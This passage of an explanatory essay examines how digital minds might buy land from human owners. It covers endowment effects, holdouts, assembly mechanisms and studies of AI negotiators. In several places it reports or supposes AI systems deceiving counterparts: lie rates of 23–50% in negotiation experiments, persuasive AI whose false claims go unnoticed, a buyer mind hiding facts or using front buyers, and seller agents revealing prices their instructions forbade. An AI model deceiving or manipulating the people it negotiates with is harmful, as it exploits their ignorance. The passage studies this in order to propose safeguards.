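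Part of such a gap could arise because owners are richer than buyers by one mug. That is why the human in the plot example would sell for 100 but bid only 80. To test this, the same researchers offered a third group, the "choosers", a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Choosers were in the same financial position as owners, but hadn't been given a mug. The typical chooser preferred the money once it reached $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay, while owners wanted $7.12.

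Later researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained their subjects carefully, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) used similar procedures and also found no gap for mugs, but did find one for lottery tickets. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (2015) could not replicate Plott and Zeiler's result. Experience also seems to matter. John List (2003) gave people at a sports card show one of two souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. About 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, close to the half expected if ownership made no difference, but less than a quarter of ordinary visitors did.

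In many experiments, people ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. The usual explanation for this gap, called the endowment effect, is that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases, which is known as loss aversion. But in a survey of 3,000 American adults by Jonathan Chapman, Mark Dean and colleagues (2017), the size of a person's endowment effect had no relation to how loss-averse they were, so the cause is unclear. The gap may also shrink for people who trade often.

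A property company might therefore sell land to a digital mind readily, while a family might want much more for its only home. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up is larger for things they don't normally buy and sell. Suppose the owner of the plot would bid only 80 for it but won't sell for less than 190 because they have lived there. The mind that would pay 400 can still buy it. The mind with wealth of 1,000 whose limit was 181 can't, although it could have if the owner's minimum had stayed at 100.

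Refusing to sell in that case may not be a mistake. An owner who really would miss the place is better off keeping it than selling for 181, but one who would be glad of the money a month later has turned down a good deal. Krier asks whether an AI agent should correct for its owner's endowment effect or represent it faithfully, and leaves the question open. The agent would have to know which kind of owner it was working for, and even the owner may not know that.

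### Willing buyers and sellers in South Africa

South Africa has tried to redistribute land on a large scale through voluntary sales. White minority governments had reserved most of the country's farmland for white owners. In 1994, the African National Congress came to power with a plan to transfer 30 percent of agricultural land within five years. Under its "willing buyer, willing seller" policy, the state gave poor households grants to buy farms at market prices, and owners could refuse to sell. The constitution allowed expropriation with compensation, but the government rarely used it.

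By 1999, only about 1 percent of the land had changed hands, and the government moved the deadline to 2014. By that year, state purchases and the return of land to dispossessed families had together transferred less than 10 percent. The agricultural economists Johann Kirsten and Wandile Sihlobo have since argued that the usual figures are too low and that the total is about a quarter. Their total includes farms that black buyers bought privately and land for which families with a claim took cash instead. Both seem reasonable to count in measuring how far voluntary deals can go, although the cash payments didn't transfer any land.

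Many politicians blamed the owners, saying they held out for inflated prices. Edward Lahiff (2007) called the policy a failed experiment. He criticised the freedom it gave owners to decide what to sell and when, but also saw small budgets and slow officials as problems. The early grants were only 16,000 rand per household, so dozens of families often had to pool their money to buy one farm. From 2006, the state increasingly bought farms itself and leased them out, so the people working the land didn't own it.

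In 2017, a panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that having to pay compensation had not been the most serious obstacle to land reform. It gave more weight to corruption, lack of political will, officials' lack of training, and the diversion of money to well-connected people. Land reform was getting less than 0.4 percent of the national budget. This is a strong point against blaming the owners, since the state had no money to make offers they could refuse. The case is also a limited guide to digital minds, because a rich one would have the money that South Africa's buyers lacked, though a poor one might be in much the same position as they were.

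Slow progress weakened support for the owners' veto. In 2021, the government tried to amend the constitution to say explicitly that the state could sometimes expropriate land without compensation, but it did not get the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. In January 2025, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which allows the state to pay nothing when that is "just and equitable" and in the public interest. Its examples include abandoned land and land that an owner leaves unused while waiting for its price to rise. The state must first try to reach an agreement with the owner on reasonable terms. But an owner who knows that the state could expropriate the land next may accept a price they would otherwise have refused.

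## Can one owner block a purchase that needs many sellers?

So far the digital mind has wanted a single plot, but a large data centre might need ten adjoining plots, and its power line might cross a hundred more. If the project needs every plot, any one owner can block it, so each has a reason to demand a large payment.

### Holdouts and people who don't want to sell

Suppose a site consists of ten plots and is worth 2,000 to a digital mind. Nine of the owners would accept 100 each, and the tenth asks for 1,500. If the tenth would also accept 100, and is asking for more only because the buyer needs every plot, that owner is a holdout. If the sale falls through, a gain of 1,000 is lost. But if the tenth owner grew up there and wouldn't sell for less than 1,500, the ten minimum prices add up to 2,400, and the sale should fail because the site is worth more to its owners than to the buyer.

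As with Taney's land, the buyer can't easily tell which of these is true. If it pays extra for a sincere attachment, the neighbours will soon claim attachments too, whether or not they have them. Owners may also refuse to sell because their land would gain value if the project went ahead next door without them. *Land-Assembly and Externalities*, which reports laboratory experiments on such cases, treats this as a source of friction as important as holdout.

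One refusal matters only when the pieces are worth much more together than apart. A power line with a gap in it carries no power, and a water source is of little use to a buyer who can't get the consent of everyone with a right to it. But a mind that wants 1,000 chips can ignore an owner who refuses and buy from someone else. The same is true of most purchases of company shares, though a buyer who wants a whole company needs every share. In that case, British law lets a bidder who has acquired 90 percent of the shares it bid for force the remaining holders to sell.

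In 1838, the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot analysed how the number of sellers affects the price, as Kominers and Weyl (2010) explain in *Concordance among Holdouts*. The price of interchangeable goods falls when more people sell them, because each seller can lose customers to the others. But if each person sells a part of a single thing, adding sellers raises the total price, because each ignores how a high price hurts the other sellers.

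Suppose the owners know only that the site is worth between 1,000 and 3,000 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Their minimum prices still add up to 1,000. Each seller names one price, and the buyer accepts all the prices or none. With n sellers, each does best by adding 2,000/(n + 1) to their minimum, and the sale happens with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Separate sellers | Total price | Chance of a sale | Owners' expected gain in total |
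|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 2,333 | 33% | 444 |
| 10 | 2,818 | 9% | 165 |
| 100 | 2,980 | 1% | 20 |

Owners who set their prices separately hurt themselves as well as the buyer. If ten owners each ask for the price that suits them best, together they can expect a third of what a single owner of the whole site could.

### The last of ten plots

Suppose everyone knows that a site of ten plots is worth 2,000 to a digital mind and that each plot's owner would accept 100. The digital mind buys nine plots for a total of 900. If those nine are useless without the tenth, it would pay up to 2,000 for the last one, because it can't recover the 900 whether or not it buys. At a price of 1,500 it should still buy, although it will have spent 2,400 on a site worth 2,000.

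The mind risks less if the plots it has already bought keep their value. If it could resell the nine plots for 100 each, it would pay at most 1,100 for the tenth and could not lose money.

A careful buyer would work out the price of the last plot before buying the first. Suppose the nine plots have no resale value and each price splits the remaining gain evenly. The tenth plot then costs 1,050, which leaves the mind 950. Owning nine plots is therefore worth 950 to the mind, so it pays 525 for the ninth and keeps 425. By the same reasoning, it pays 262.50 for the eighth and keeps 162.50, then pays 131.25 for the seventh and keeps 31.25. Owning six plots is therefore worth only 31.25, but the sixth would cost at least 100, so the mind won't buy it and has no reason to buy the first five.

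In general, a buyer with n plots left to buy should continue only if the site is worth more than 100(2ⁿ − 1). For ten plots that is 102,300, about a hundred times what the owners would accept in total. Greater intelligence would help the mind only by making it give up sooner.

### A hundred owners

A purchase can also fail when no owner is bluffing. If each of 100 owners independently accepts an offer with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With ten owners, it is about 60 percent. To have an even chance with 100 owners, the buyer needs an offer that each accepts with probability of about 0.993. But if any 90 of the 100 plots would do, the original offer succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

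The buyer could raise its offer, but Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this kind of failure has no general solution. They consider a project that everyone must agree to, when each person's gain or loss is known only to them and independent of everyone else's. Under mild conditions, the probability of approving a worthwhile project goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, the project almost never goes ahead even though everybody knows it is worthwhile.

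Suppose each owner's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the site is worth 120 per plot to the buyer. With 100 owners, the minimums will almost certainly add up to about 10,000, well below the 12,000 the buyer would pay. But if the buyer offers everyone 120, each owner has a 70% chance of accepting, and the chance that all 100 accept is practically zero. Asking the owners for their minimums doesn't help, because any one owner's exaggeration is very unlikely to be what stops the sale, so each can claim a minimum near 150 at little risk. Kominers and Weyl conclude that a buyer who can't use coercion must pay every owner close to the most that any of them could want, which here would total about 15,000, more than the site is worth to the buyer.

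A buyer who valued the site at 160 per plot could offer everyone 150. A very rich super-beneficiary may therefore avoid the problem, as long as no owner's minimum is far above the rest. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem for public projects also assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the number of participants, as Xi and Xie (2021) point out in *Strength in Numbers*. If the cost stays fixed, voluntary schemes work better as more people join, as Martin Hellwig showed in 2003. A land purchase usually resembles the first case, because the buyer must pay each additional owner.

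### What happens in experiments

In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) put students into groups of one buyer and four sellers. Each seller's plot was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to them in play money, and the four plots together were worth between $300,000 and $1.25 million to the buyer. Everyone knew these ranges, but each person knew only their own exact value. Buyers made binding offers for up to five rounds and lost 5 percent of their earnings for each extra round. A buyer who failed to get all four plots could resell the ones they had for $100,000 each.

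A purchase would have created value in 24 of the 30 negotiations, but buyers completed only half of those. Almost half the sellers turned down an offer worth more to them than their plot. Buyers lost money in 19 negotiations, and sellers took about 95 percent of the total gains.

Purchases failed less often in the earlier experiments that DeSantis and colleagues review, at 9.8 percent of the time on average. The failure rate varied from 0 to 59.4 percent, so the details of the bargaining matter a lot. DeSantis and colleagues let the sellers chat with each other between offers, which may have helped them hold out together.

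In another experiment, Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, varied the number of sellers from one to four and found that the buyer earned less as the number rose. Making delay costly reduced holdout but also lowered both sides' earnings. The last seller may have less of an advantage than the ten-plot example suggests. Some of the results in Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, contradict the usual view that it pays to sell last, though there were only two sellers, delay cost nothing, and everyone knew all the values.

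Evidence from real sales is harder to interpret. Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz (2016) found that land in Los Angeles sold for 15 to 40 percent more when the buyer later combined it with neighbouring land. Some of those sellers may have been holding out for a higher price, and others may have liked living there. Sales records also omit the projects that buyers abandoned.

### Deals that leave every owner free to refuse

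The simplest protection for a buyer is a contract that takes effect only if every owner signs. If the digital mind has conditional contracts with nine owners at 150 each, for a total of 1,350, it would pay at most 650 for the tenth plot instead of 2,000. If the last owner refuses, it loses only time. It could also promise all ten owners the same price. Nobody could then get more than 200, because any increase for the last owner would also go to the other nine. But an owner who sincerely wanted 500 would block the sale, even though the buyer could have afforded to pay that one owner more.

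Conditional contracts keep the purchase voluntary because every owner can still veto it. They also did well in an experiment by Carl Kitchens and Alex Roomets (2015), described by DeSantis and colleagues, in which a buyer negotiated with four sellers one after another and everyone knew all the values. Some buyers used conditional contracts, while others could take a plot by paying a court fee equal to a quarter of the available gains. The total gains in the two versions differed by only 1.5 percent. In a different experiment, Winn and McCarter found that the power to take land saved time, but litigation wasted about as much as the saved time was worth. Conditional contracts don't remove the difficulty that Mailath and Postlewaite identified, however, because it arises even when no buyer can be left with only part of a site.

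A buyer can also hide that it needs every plot. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company used front companies to buy about 27,000 acres in Florida for roughly $5 million, and nearby land prices jumped once the press revealed who was buying. A digital mind could similarly send ten apparently unrelated buyers to the ten owners, each offering a little over 100. Each owner could still refuse but wouldn't know how much their refusal was worth, which raises a question about informed consent. Secrecy might become harder to keep if every owner had an AI agent watching local sales, and it wouldn't persuade anyone who really didn't want to move.

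Rival sites weaken holdouts without deception, and every owner can still refuse to sell. If two groups of ten owners have equally good sites, a group that asks for too much loses the sale to the other. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues found that competition between sellers reduced both holdout and the total price. For a power line, even a way around each individual owner helps. Suppose each of the 100 properties on the route has one alternative beside it, whose owner also accepts with probability 0.95. The chance that both owners refuse at any one point is 0.25 percent, and the chance of completing the line rises from 0.6 to 78 percent.

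*Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, also by Kominers and Weyl, considers when such competition can partly or fully replace coercion. Digital minds may be well placed to use it because servers can run in many places, but a particular spring or mountain pass may have no substitute.

### The bargaining club

Krier proposes that neighbours pool their AI agents in a voluntary "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters a minimum price, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer accepts, every owner gets the same price. In Cournot's terms, the club turns ten sellers into one. Using the figures in the table above, the chance of a sale would rise from 9 to 50 percent and the owners' expected gain from 165 to 500.

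Krier says members would have no reason to exaggerate their minimum price, because a higher figure could block the deal but couldn't increase their payment. A higher figure could increase their payment, however, if the club calculates its offer from members' figures. When everyone gets the same price, that price has to satisfy the member with the highest minimum, who can raise it by exaggerating.

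The club would need to get its price from somewhere else. *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) proposes an auction in which rival buyers bid for the whole site. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which the owners divide in fixed shares. The sale goes ahead only if each owner's share is at least the minimum that owner named. If the second-highest bid is 1,600, each of ten owners with equal shares gets 160. Owners can't change that amount by misstating their minimums, so they do best to name them truthfully.

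An owner with a true minimum of 170 would stop this sale, even if the other nine wanted 100 each and all ten minimums added up to just 1,070. Grossman and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no other scheme can create more value if it must also make honesty the best policy, need no outside money and never leave an owner worse off. They admit that their scheme may do little to solve the holdout problem. It compels owners to take part and name a price, but nobody has to sell for less than that price.

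Krier's version is more voluntary, since owners can choose whether to join, but each owner can expect to gain more by staying out while the others form a club. On the table's figures, each member of a ten-owner club can expect a gain of 50. If one owner leaves and bargains alone, there are two sellers, and that owner can expect 222 while the remaining nine get about 25 each. If all ten stay out, their average gain falls back to 16.50 each.

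### Letting the neighbours decide

To stop one owner from blocking a purchase, a law could require all the owners to join a group that decides for everyone. *Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills, 2008) proposes giving neighbourhoods a structure like that of a condominium, so that residents decide together whether to sell, and share the proceeds if they do. The group can turn down a project it dislikes, which it can't do under eminent domain. But an owner who votes against a sale may still have to leave if the group approves it.

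A majority can also approve a harmful sale. Suppose 51 owners would sell for 100 each and 49 for no less than 300, and a digital mind offers 150 per plot because the whole site is worth 16,000 to it. The 51 outvote the other 49. The mind gains 1,000, but the owners together receive 15,000 for land worth 19,800 to them. For the 49, this is a taking with inadequate compensation, even though the buyer paid a price that the district accepted.

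A related device, land readjustment, lets most owners stay. They pool their land and get back smaller plots that should be worth more after redevelopment. Several dozen countries have used it, including Japan, Korea and Taiwan, according to the Cato Institute's *Reassembling Fragmented Land*. In Japan, an association of owners can go ahead if two-thirds agree, so a minority can still be overruled. Land readjustment would suit a digital mind only if it did not need the whole area.

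Kominers and Weyl try to account for how strongly each owner objects. In their "Concordance" schemes, each owner has a fixed share of the buyer's offer, and an owner who changes the group's decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the other owners. Suppose the buyer offers 1,600 to ten owners with equal shares, so each would get 160. If nine would accept as little as 100, they would gain 540 in total from the sale, and the tenth would have to pay a tax of 540 to block it.

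| Tenth owner's true minimum | Loss to the tenth owner from selling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 340 | The sale goes ahead and the tenth owner gets 160 |
| 900 | 740 | The tenth owner keeps the plot and pays a tax of 540 |

An owner whose true minimum is 500 could block the sale by claiming 900, but would then owe 540 in tax on a plot worth 500 to them, so accepting 160 is better. An owner whose true minimum is 900 does better to block the sale and pay the tax, which leaves them 360 ahead instead of 160. The scheme therefore separates sincere objectors from holdouts, which ordinary negotiation can't do.

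The drawback is that the first owner loses a plot worth 500 for 160, and the second has to pay to keep their own property. Kominers and Weyl accept that they are giving up part of the individual veto. In the 2011 version of *Concordance Among Holdouts*, they guarantee owners only the best estimate of their valuation that can be made from other people's information. The community as a whole can still refuse to sell, but for an individual the arrangement is closer to a liability rule than to voluntary purchase.

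### Taxing a high asking price

A different approach is to make owners pay for naming a high price. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman (2008) suggest that each owner declare a price, pay a tax based on it, and have to sell to anyone who offers that much. Suppose the owner's true minimum is r, the declared price is x, a buyer will pay that price with probability p, and the tax is T. On average the owner ends up with

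r + p(x − r) − T.

Declaring a higher price brings the owner more if a buyer comes but makes a sale less likely. Let x be the declared price, r the lowest price the owner would accept, and p the chance of a sale at x. If the state sets the tax to rise by p for each extra unit declared, the extra tax cancels the expected gain from a higher sale price. This leaves only the effect of the change in the chance of a sale, (x − r) × dp/dx. Since dp/dx is negative, the owner gains by lowering any price above r and raising any price below it. The owner therefore does best by declaring r, provided the state knows how likely a purchase is at each price.

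DeSantis and colleagues tested this tax and a milder one that let sellers refuse any offer but taxed them on the highest offer they refused. Both tests used the same 30 sets of values as the original experiment.

| | Ordinary property tax | Tax on refused offers | Tax on declared prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile purchases completed | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 41% | 50% | 92% |
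| Buyers' total gain | $0.2 million | $3 million | $5.6 million |
| Sellers' total gain | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |

Both taxes helped buyers complete more purchases, although the increase in total gains from 41 to 50 percent was not statistically significant. Under the tax on declared prices, 94 percent of sellers declared more than their true value, but not by enough to prevent most purchases. A computer program also replaced the human buyer and bought whenever the total price was below the buyer's value, so no buyer gave up in frustration and haggling caused no delay. Avoiding delay accounted for almost half of the improvement over the original version. A later study with a flat rate, *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (2022), also found more completed purchases and larger gains.

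The tax can be very heavy when buyers are likely to appear. In the experiment, four honest sellers with plots worth $125,000 would each have owed $93,750, though DeSantis and colleagues returned the revenue to sellers in other groups. Land that digital minds often wanted to buy would be taxed in the same way. Owners would choose the price at which they could lose their homes, but they couldn't refuse a buyer who met it, so the sale wouldn't be voluntary in the ordinary sense.

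Krier suggests a narrower fee for owners who repeatedly name extreme prices. He would also make any group that blocks a project reimburse the people who would have benefited from it. If one owner in the ten-plot example had to reimburse the whole lost gain, refusing would cost 1,000. The right to refuse would then be of little use to anyone who couldn't afford to pay that.

Taxing refused offers still lets owners legally refuse to sell, but a rich buyer could exploit the tax. Suppose a digital mind knows that an owner won't sell for less than 1,500, and offers 1,400 expecting a refusal. At the experiment's rate of 10 percent, the refusal raises the owner's yearly tax on a plot previously assessed at 100 from 10 to 140, while the failed offer costs the mind nothing. After a few years of paying the higher tax, the owner may accept 1,400.

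## What happens when the buyer bargains better than the seller?

A digital mind that wants a plot of land may have studied every recorded land sale and rehearsed the negotiation a million times, while the human owner may have sold only one house before. The mind might therefore push the price down almost to the lowest the owner would accept, which would still leave the owner slightly better off than without a sale. It might also mislead the owner about what the land is worth, which could leave the owner worse off.

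### Low prices and hidden facts

Suppose the mind would again pay up to 400 for the plot, but bargains the price down to 105. The owner, who would have accepted 100, is still better off, but only by 5.

Now suppose the mind has worked out from scattered public records that a power company will build a substation beside the plot. In a year, many buyers will offer 300 for the plot. The owner doesn't know this, would still accept 100, and sells for 120.

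| | Price | Gain the owner expects | Owner's actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled buyer, no hidden facts | 105 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer who knows about the substation | 120 | 20 | −180 |

The owner who got the higher price is the one who loses, because waiting a year would have brought in 300. A minimum price protects owners only if they understand what they are selling. Accepting 120 shows only that this owner thought the plot was worth no more than that to them.

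The sale is still efficient, because the plot goes to the mind, which values it most. But hidden facts can also prevent good sales. Suppose half of all would-be buyers know something that will make a plot worth 300, while the rest want an ordinary plot that is worth 100 to its owner. An owner who can't tell these buyers apart should value the plot at 200 on average and refuse any offer below that. An honest mind that would have paid 180 for an ordinary plot then can't buy it, and it and the owner miss a combined gain of 80. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, where the seller knows more than the buyer. Honest digital minds therefore have their own reason to want rules against exploiting ignorant sellers.

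### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better negotiators than others. In December 2025, the company set up a market in second-hand goods for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Its AI, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A Claude agent with $100 to spend then advertised items, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals on each employee's behalf without consulting them.

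Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in their belongings and exchanged them. Nobody learned which market was real until after a survey.

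People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, and they got better prices.

| Comparison | Difference in price |
|---|---|
| Same item sold by Opus instead of Haiku, mixed markets only | $3.64 higher |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller, all markets | $2.68 higher |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer, all markets | $2.45 lower |

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These gaps are large given that the median price was $12.

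The people who lost out hardly noticed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. This isn't very surprising, since someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that it could have sold for $65. The owner who sells the plot for 105 might be just as satisfied.

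The main limit of the experiment is that AI agents represented humans on both sides. It shows what a strong model can do to a weak one, but doesn't directly show how a human would fare negotiating alone. The participants were also volunteers from one company selling cheap things to their colleagues, Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and both models are now outdated.

Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference after adjusting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. In a large competition between AI agents, however, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that more dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they made, although warmth also mattered a lot to success. An owner probably can't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough.

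### Humans against an AI buyer

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school each tried to sell a small property to GPT-5. The two sides exchanged messages for up to six rounds and could negotiate only the price. In the 68 negotiations of the main analysis, the students got 39.7 percent of the surplus on average.

For the plot, that share would mean a price of about 219, compared with 250 under an even split. This is a real loss for the seller, but the price is still far above 105. The loss could be larger in practice, because GPT-5 is well behind the best current models and most landowners have no recent training in negotiation.

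The students did better when they negotiated the salary, bonus, start date and location of a job with GPT-5, which played either the recruiter or the candidate. They got 53.8 percent of the surplus across 40 negotiations, though a lead that small could easily be due to chance. They had also just had lessons on this kind of negotiation, so it isn't clear whether the task or the teaching helped them. A landowner could try to copy them by bargaining over the moving date as well as the price.

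Zhu and colleagues also used AI judges to estimate how often models lied when they negotiated with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 percent when several terms were negotiable and 50 percent when only the price was. This is likely because negotiators who can discuss only the price rely on claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the other side can't check. When several terms were negotiable, a model that lied to an honest opponent got only about 3 percentage points more of the surplus.

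Human prejudice against AI may give sellers some protection. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two members could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, players with that label got lower opening offers and earned about 18 percent less than the others. A digital mind might therefore have to offer more than a human buyer would, unless it bought through a human or a company.

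The same prejudice could hurt an owner who uses an AI agent, since the gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. But humans made the low offers, and a digital mind might not share their prejudice.

A buyer who wants to mislead an owner about the future value of land needs to be persuasive as well as good at haggling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

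People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied. An owner might do better, because someone selling a home has much more reason to check claims than someone discussing politics for a survey.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the speed and length of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A law could set the same limits for digital minds that negotiate with human owners, though a mind might get around them by sending the owner a long report.

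### Would a fast mind be in a hurry?

Even brilliant negotiators may accept a bad price if they lose a lot by waiting. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled how patience affects bargaining. In his model, a buyer and a seller take turns to propose a division of the surplus. Each refusal delays the deal by one round, which multiplies its value to the seller by δs and to the buyer by δb, both below 1. A party whose δ is close to 1 loses little by waiting. Both sides reason perfectly, know each other's δ, and can continue for as many rounds as they like.

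Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. A seller who refuses will get y one round later, which is worth δs·y now. The buyer therefore offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δs·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δb·x. Putting the two together gives the share of a buyer who proposes first:

x = (1 − δs)/(1 − δbδs).

For the plot, with its surplus of 300, patience makes a huge difference to the price.

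| δs (seller) | δb (buyer) | Buyer's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9% | 372 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 249 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 92% | 125 |

Rubinstein wrote about bargainers in general, so applying his result to digital minds requires a guess about how they experience delay. Suppose a mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and the owner takes a day to answer each offer. The mind then experiences a wait of nearly three years for each answer. If it discounts the future by 5 percent per experienced year, and the owner by 5 percent per calendar year, the mind gets about 0.1 percent of the surplus under his formula. It would pay almost 400 regardless of its intelligence.

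There are good reasons to doubt that owners would do so well. A digital mind could pause itself or do other work until the owner answered. By waiting a day, it also wouldn't lose a larger share of the land's usefulness than a human buyer would, because a day is the same tiny fraction of the plot's life for both. It might even be more patient than the owner. A mind with backups could expect to exist for thousands of years, while an owner aged 80 can't hold out for ten, and an owner with a debt due on Friday can't hold out for a week. Krier gives the similar example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory.

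A skilled buyer could also hide its impatience. In Rubinstein's model, each bargainer knows how impatient the other is, but a real owner would have to guess. Liang and Xu point out that someone who negotiates through an AI agent can make it more patient than they are. In their experiments, the patience figures in the agents' instructions explained 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design produced. But each side knew the other's figure. If a fast mind could announce any figure it liked, the owner would have no reason to believe it.

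The mind would do best if it could rule out further bargaining, because a seller who can't make a counteroffer has to accept 100 or not sell. A digital mind might do this by handing the purchase to a simple program that makes one offer and then deletes itself. Humans don't always give in to such tactics. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse, people turn down roughly half of the offers below a fifth of the total. But the owner of the plot doesn't know that the mind would pay 400, so they may not find an offer of 105 insulting.

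### An agent for every seller

The obvious way to match a skilled buyer is to give the owner a skilled AI representative. In the experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people did better when an AI negotiated for them than when it only advised them. Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that these participants still preferred the adviser because it left them in control.

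A bad representative could leave a seller worse off than having none. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some small models acting for sellers often revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, although their instructions forbade it. More capable models can be poor sellers too. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Buyers might also learn to manipulate agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites experiments in which ratings, product order and wording caused large and predictable shifts in what AI shoppers chose.

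An agent can also misunderstand its client. In Project Deal, one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Selling a home to the wrong buyer would be far more serious. Zhu and colleagues screened their models with a sale that should never go through, because the seller cared more about preserving the site's current use than about any price. They kept only the models that refused it every time. An owner's agent should have to pass a similar test.

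If only rich owners could afford good agents, poor owners would keep losing in negotiations. Krier compares publicly funded agents to public defenders, the lawyers American courts provide for defendants who can't pay. He also suggests vouchers that people could spend on an agent of their choice for important matters, which would surely include selling a home. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent good enough to be useful.

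Public defenders are often badly overworked, so the comparison is not entirely encouraging. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a state which relies on a single provider may become locked into it. That would be especially risky for landowners, because if they all used the same public agent, a digital mind could practise against a copy until it found a weakness, then exploit it against every owner. Vouchers would make this harder, because owners could choose different agents.

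Giving the owner an agent as good as the buyer's might not be enough if the buyer could run ten thousand agents to investigate a plot while the owner had one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal to give agents credentials so that each deals only with agents of similar ability. This would help only if the law required digital minds to negotiate through certified agents instead of directly. Even then, a digital mind could do its own research and write its agent's instructions.

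A neutral AI can help both sides, but it probably won't correct a bad price. Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed, an AI interviewed each side in confidence and proposed new terms, which took effect only if both accepted, as they did 87 percent of the time. The method works because a buyer who urgently needs the domain can safely admit it once the price is settled. The owner of the plot might learn that the mind doesn't need the land until autumn, and get to stay for the summer. But the proposals rarely changed the price, and a mind that had just bought the plot for 105 would have no reason to agree to pay more.

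### Making the buyer tell

A good agent might find the public records about the substation, but it couldn't discover facts that only the buyer had. The law could require buyers to disclose them, but American courts have long hesitated to require this. In 1815, a merchant named Organ bought a large amount of tobacco in New Orleans just after hearing that the war with Britain was over, from a seller who hadn't heard. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent, because the peace would end the British blockade. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the Supreme Court held that a buyer need not share such news, but must not say or do anything to deceive the seller.

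In 1978, the legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended this kind of silence in cases where the buyer deliberately sought the information. If buyers had to give away everything they found, few would bother to look. This argument is strong when the research reveals a new use for the land, but weaker for the substation. The power company will build it anyway, so finding out a year early mostly moves money from the owner to the buyer.

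A duty to disclose would also cost a digital mind less than it would cost a speculator. Once the owner knows about the substation, they won't sell the plot for less than about 300. A speculator who planned to resell at 300 then gains nothing, but a mind that values the land at 400 can still gain up to 100.

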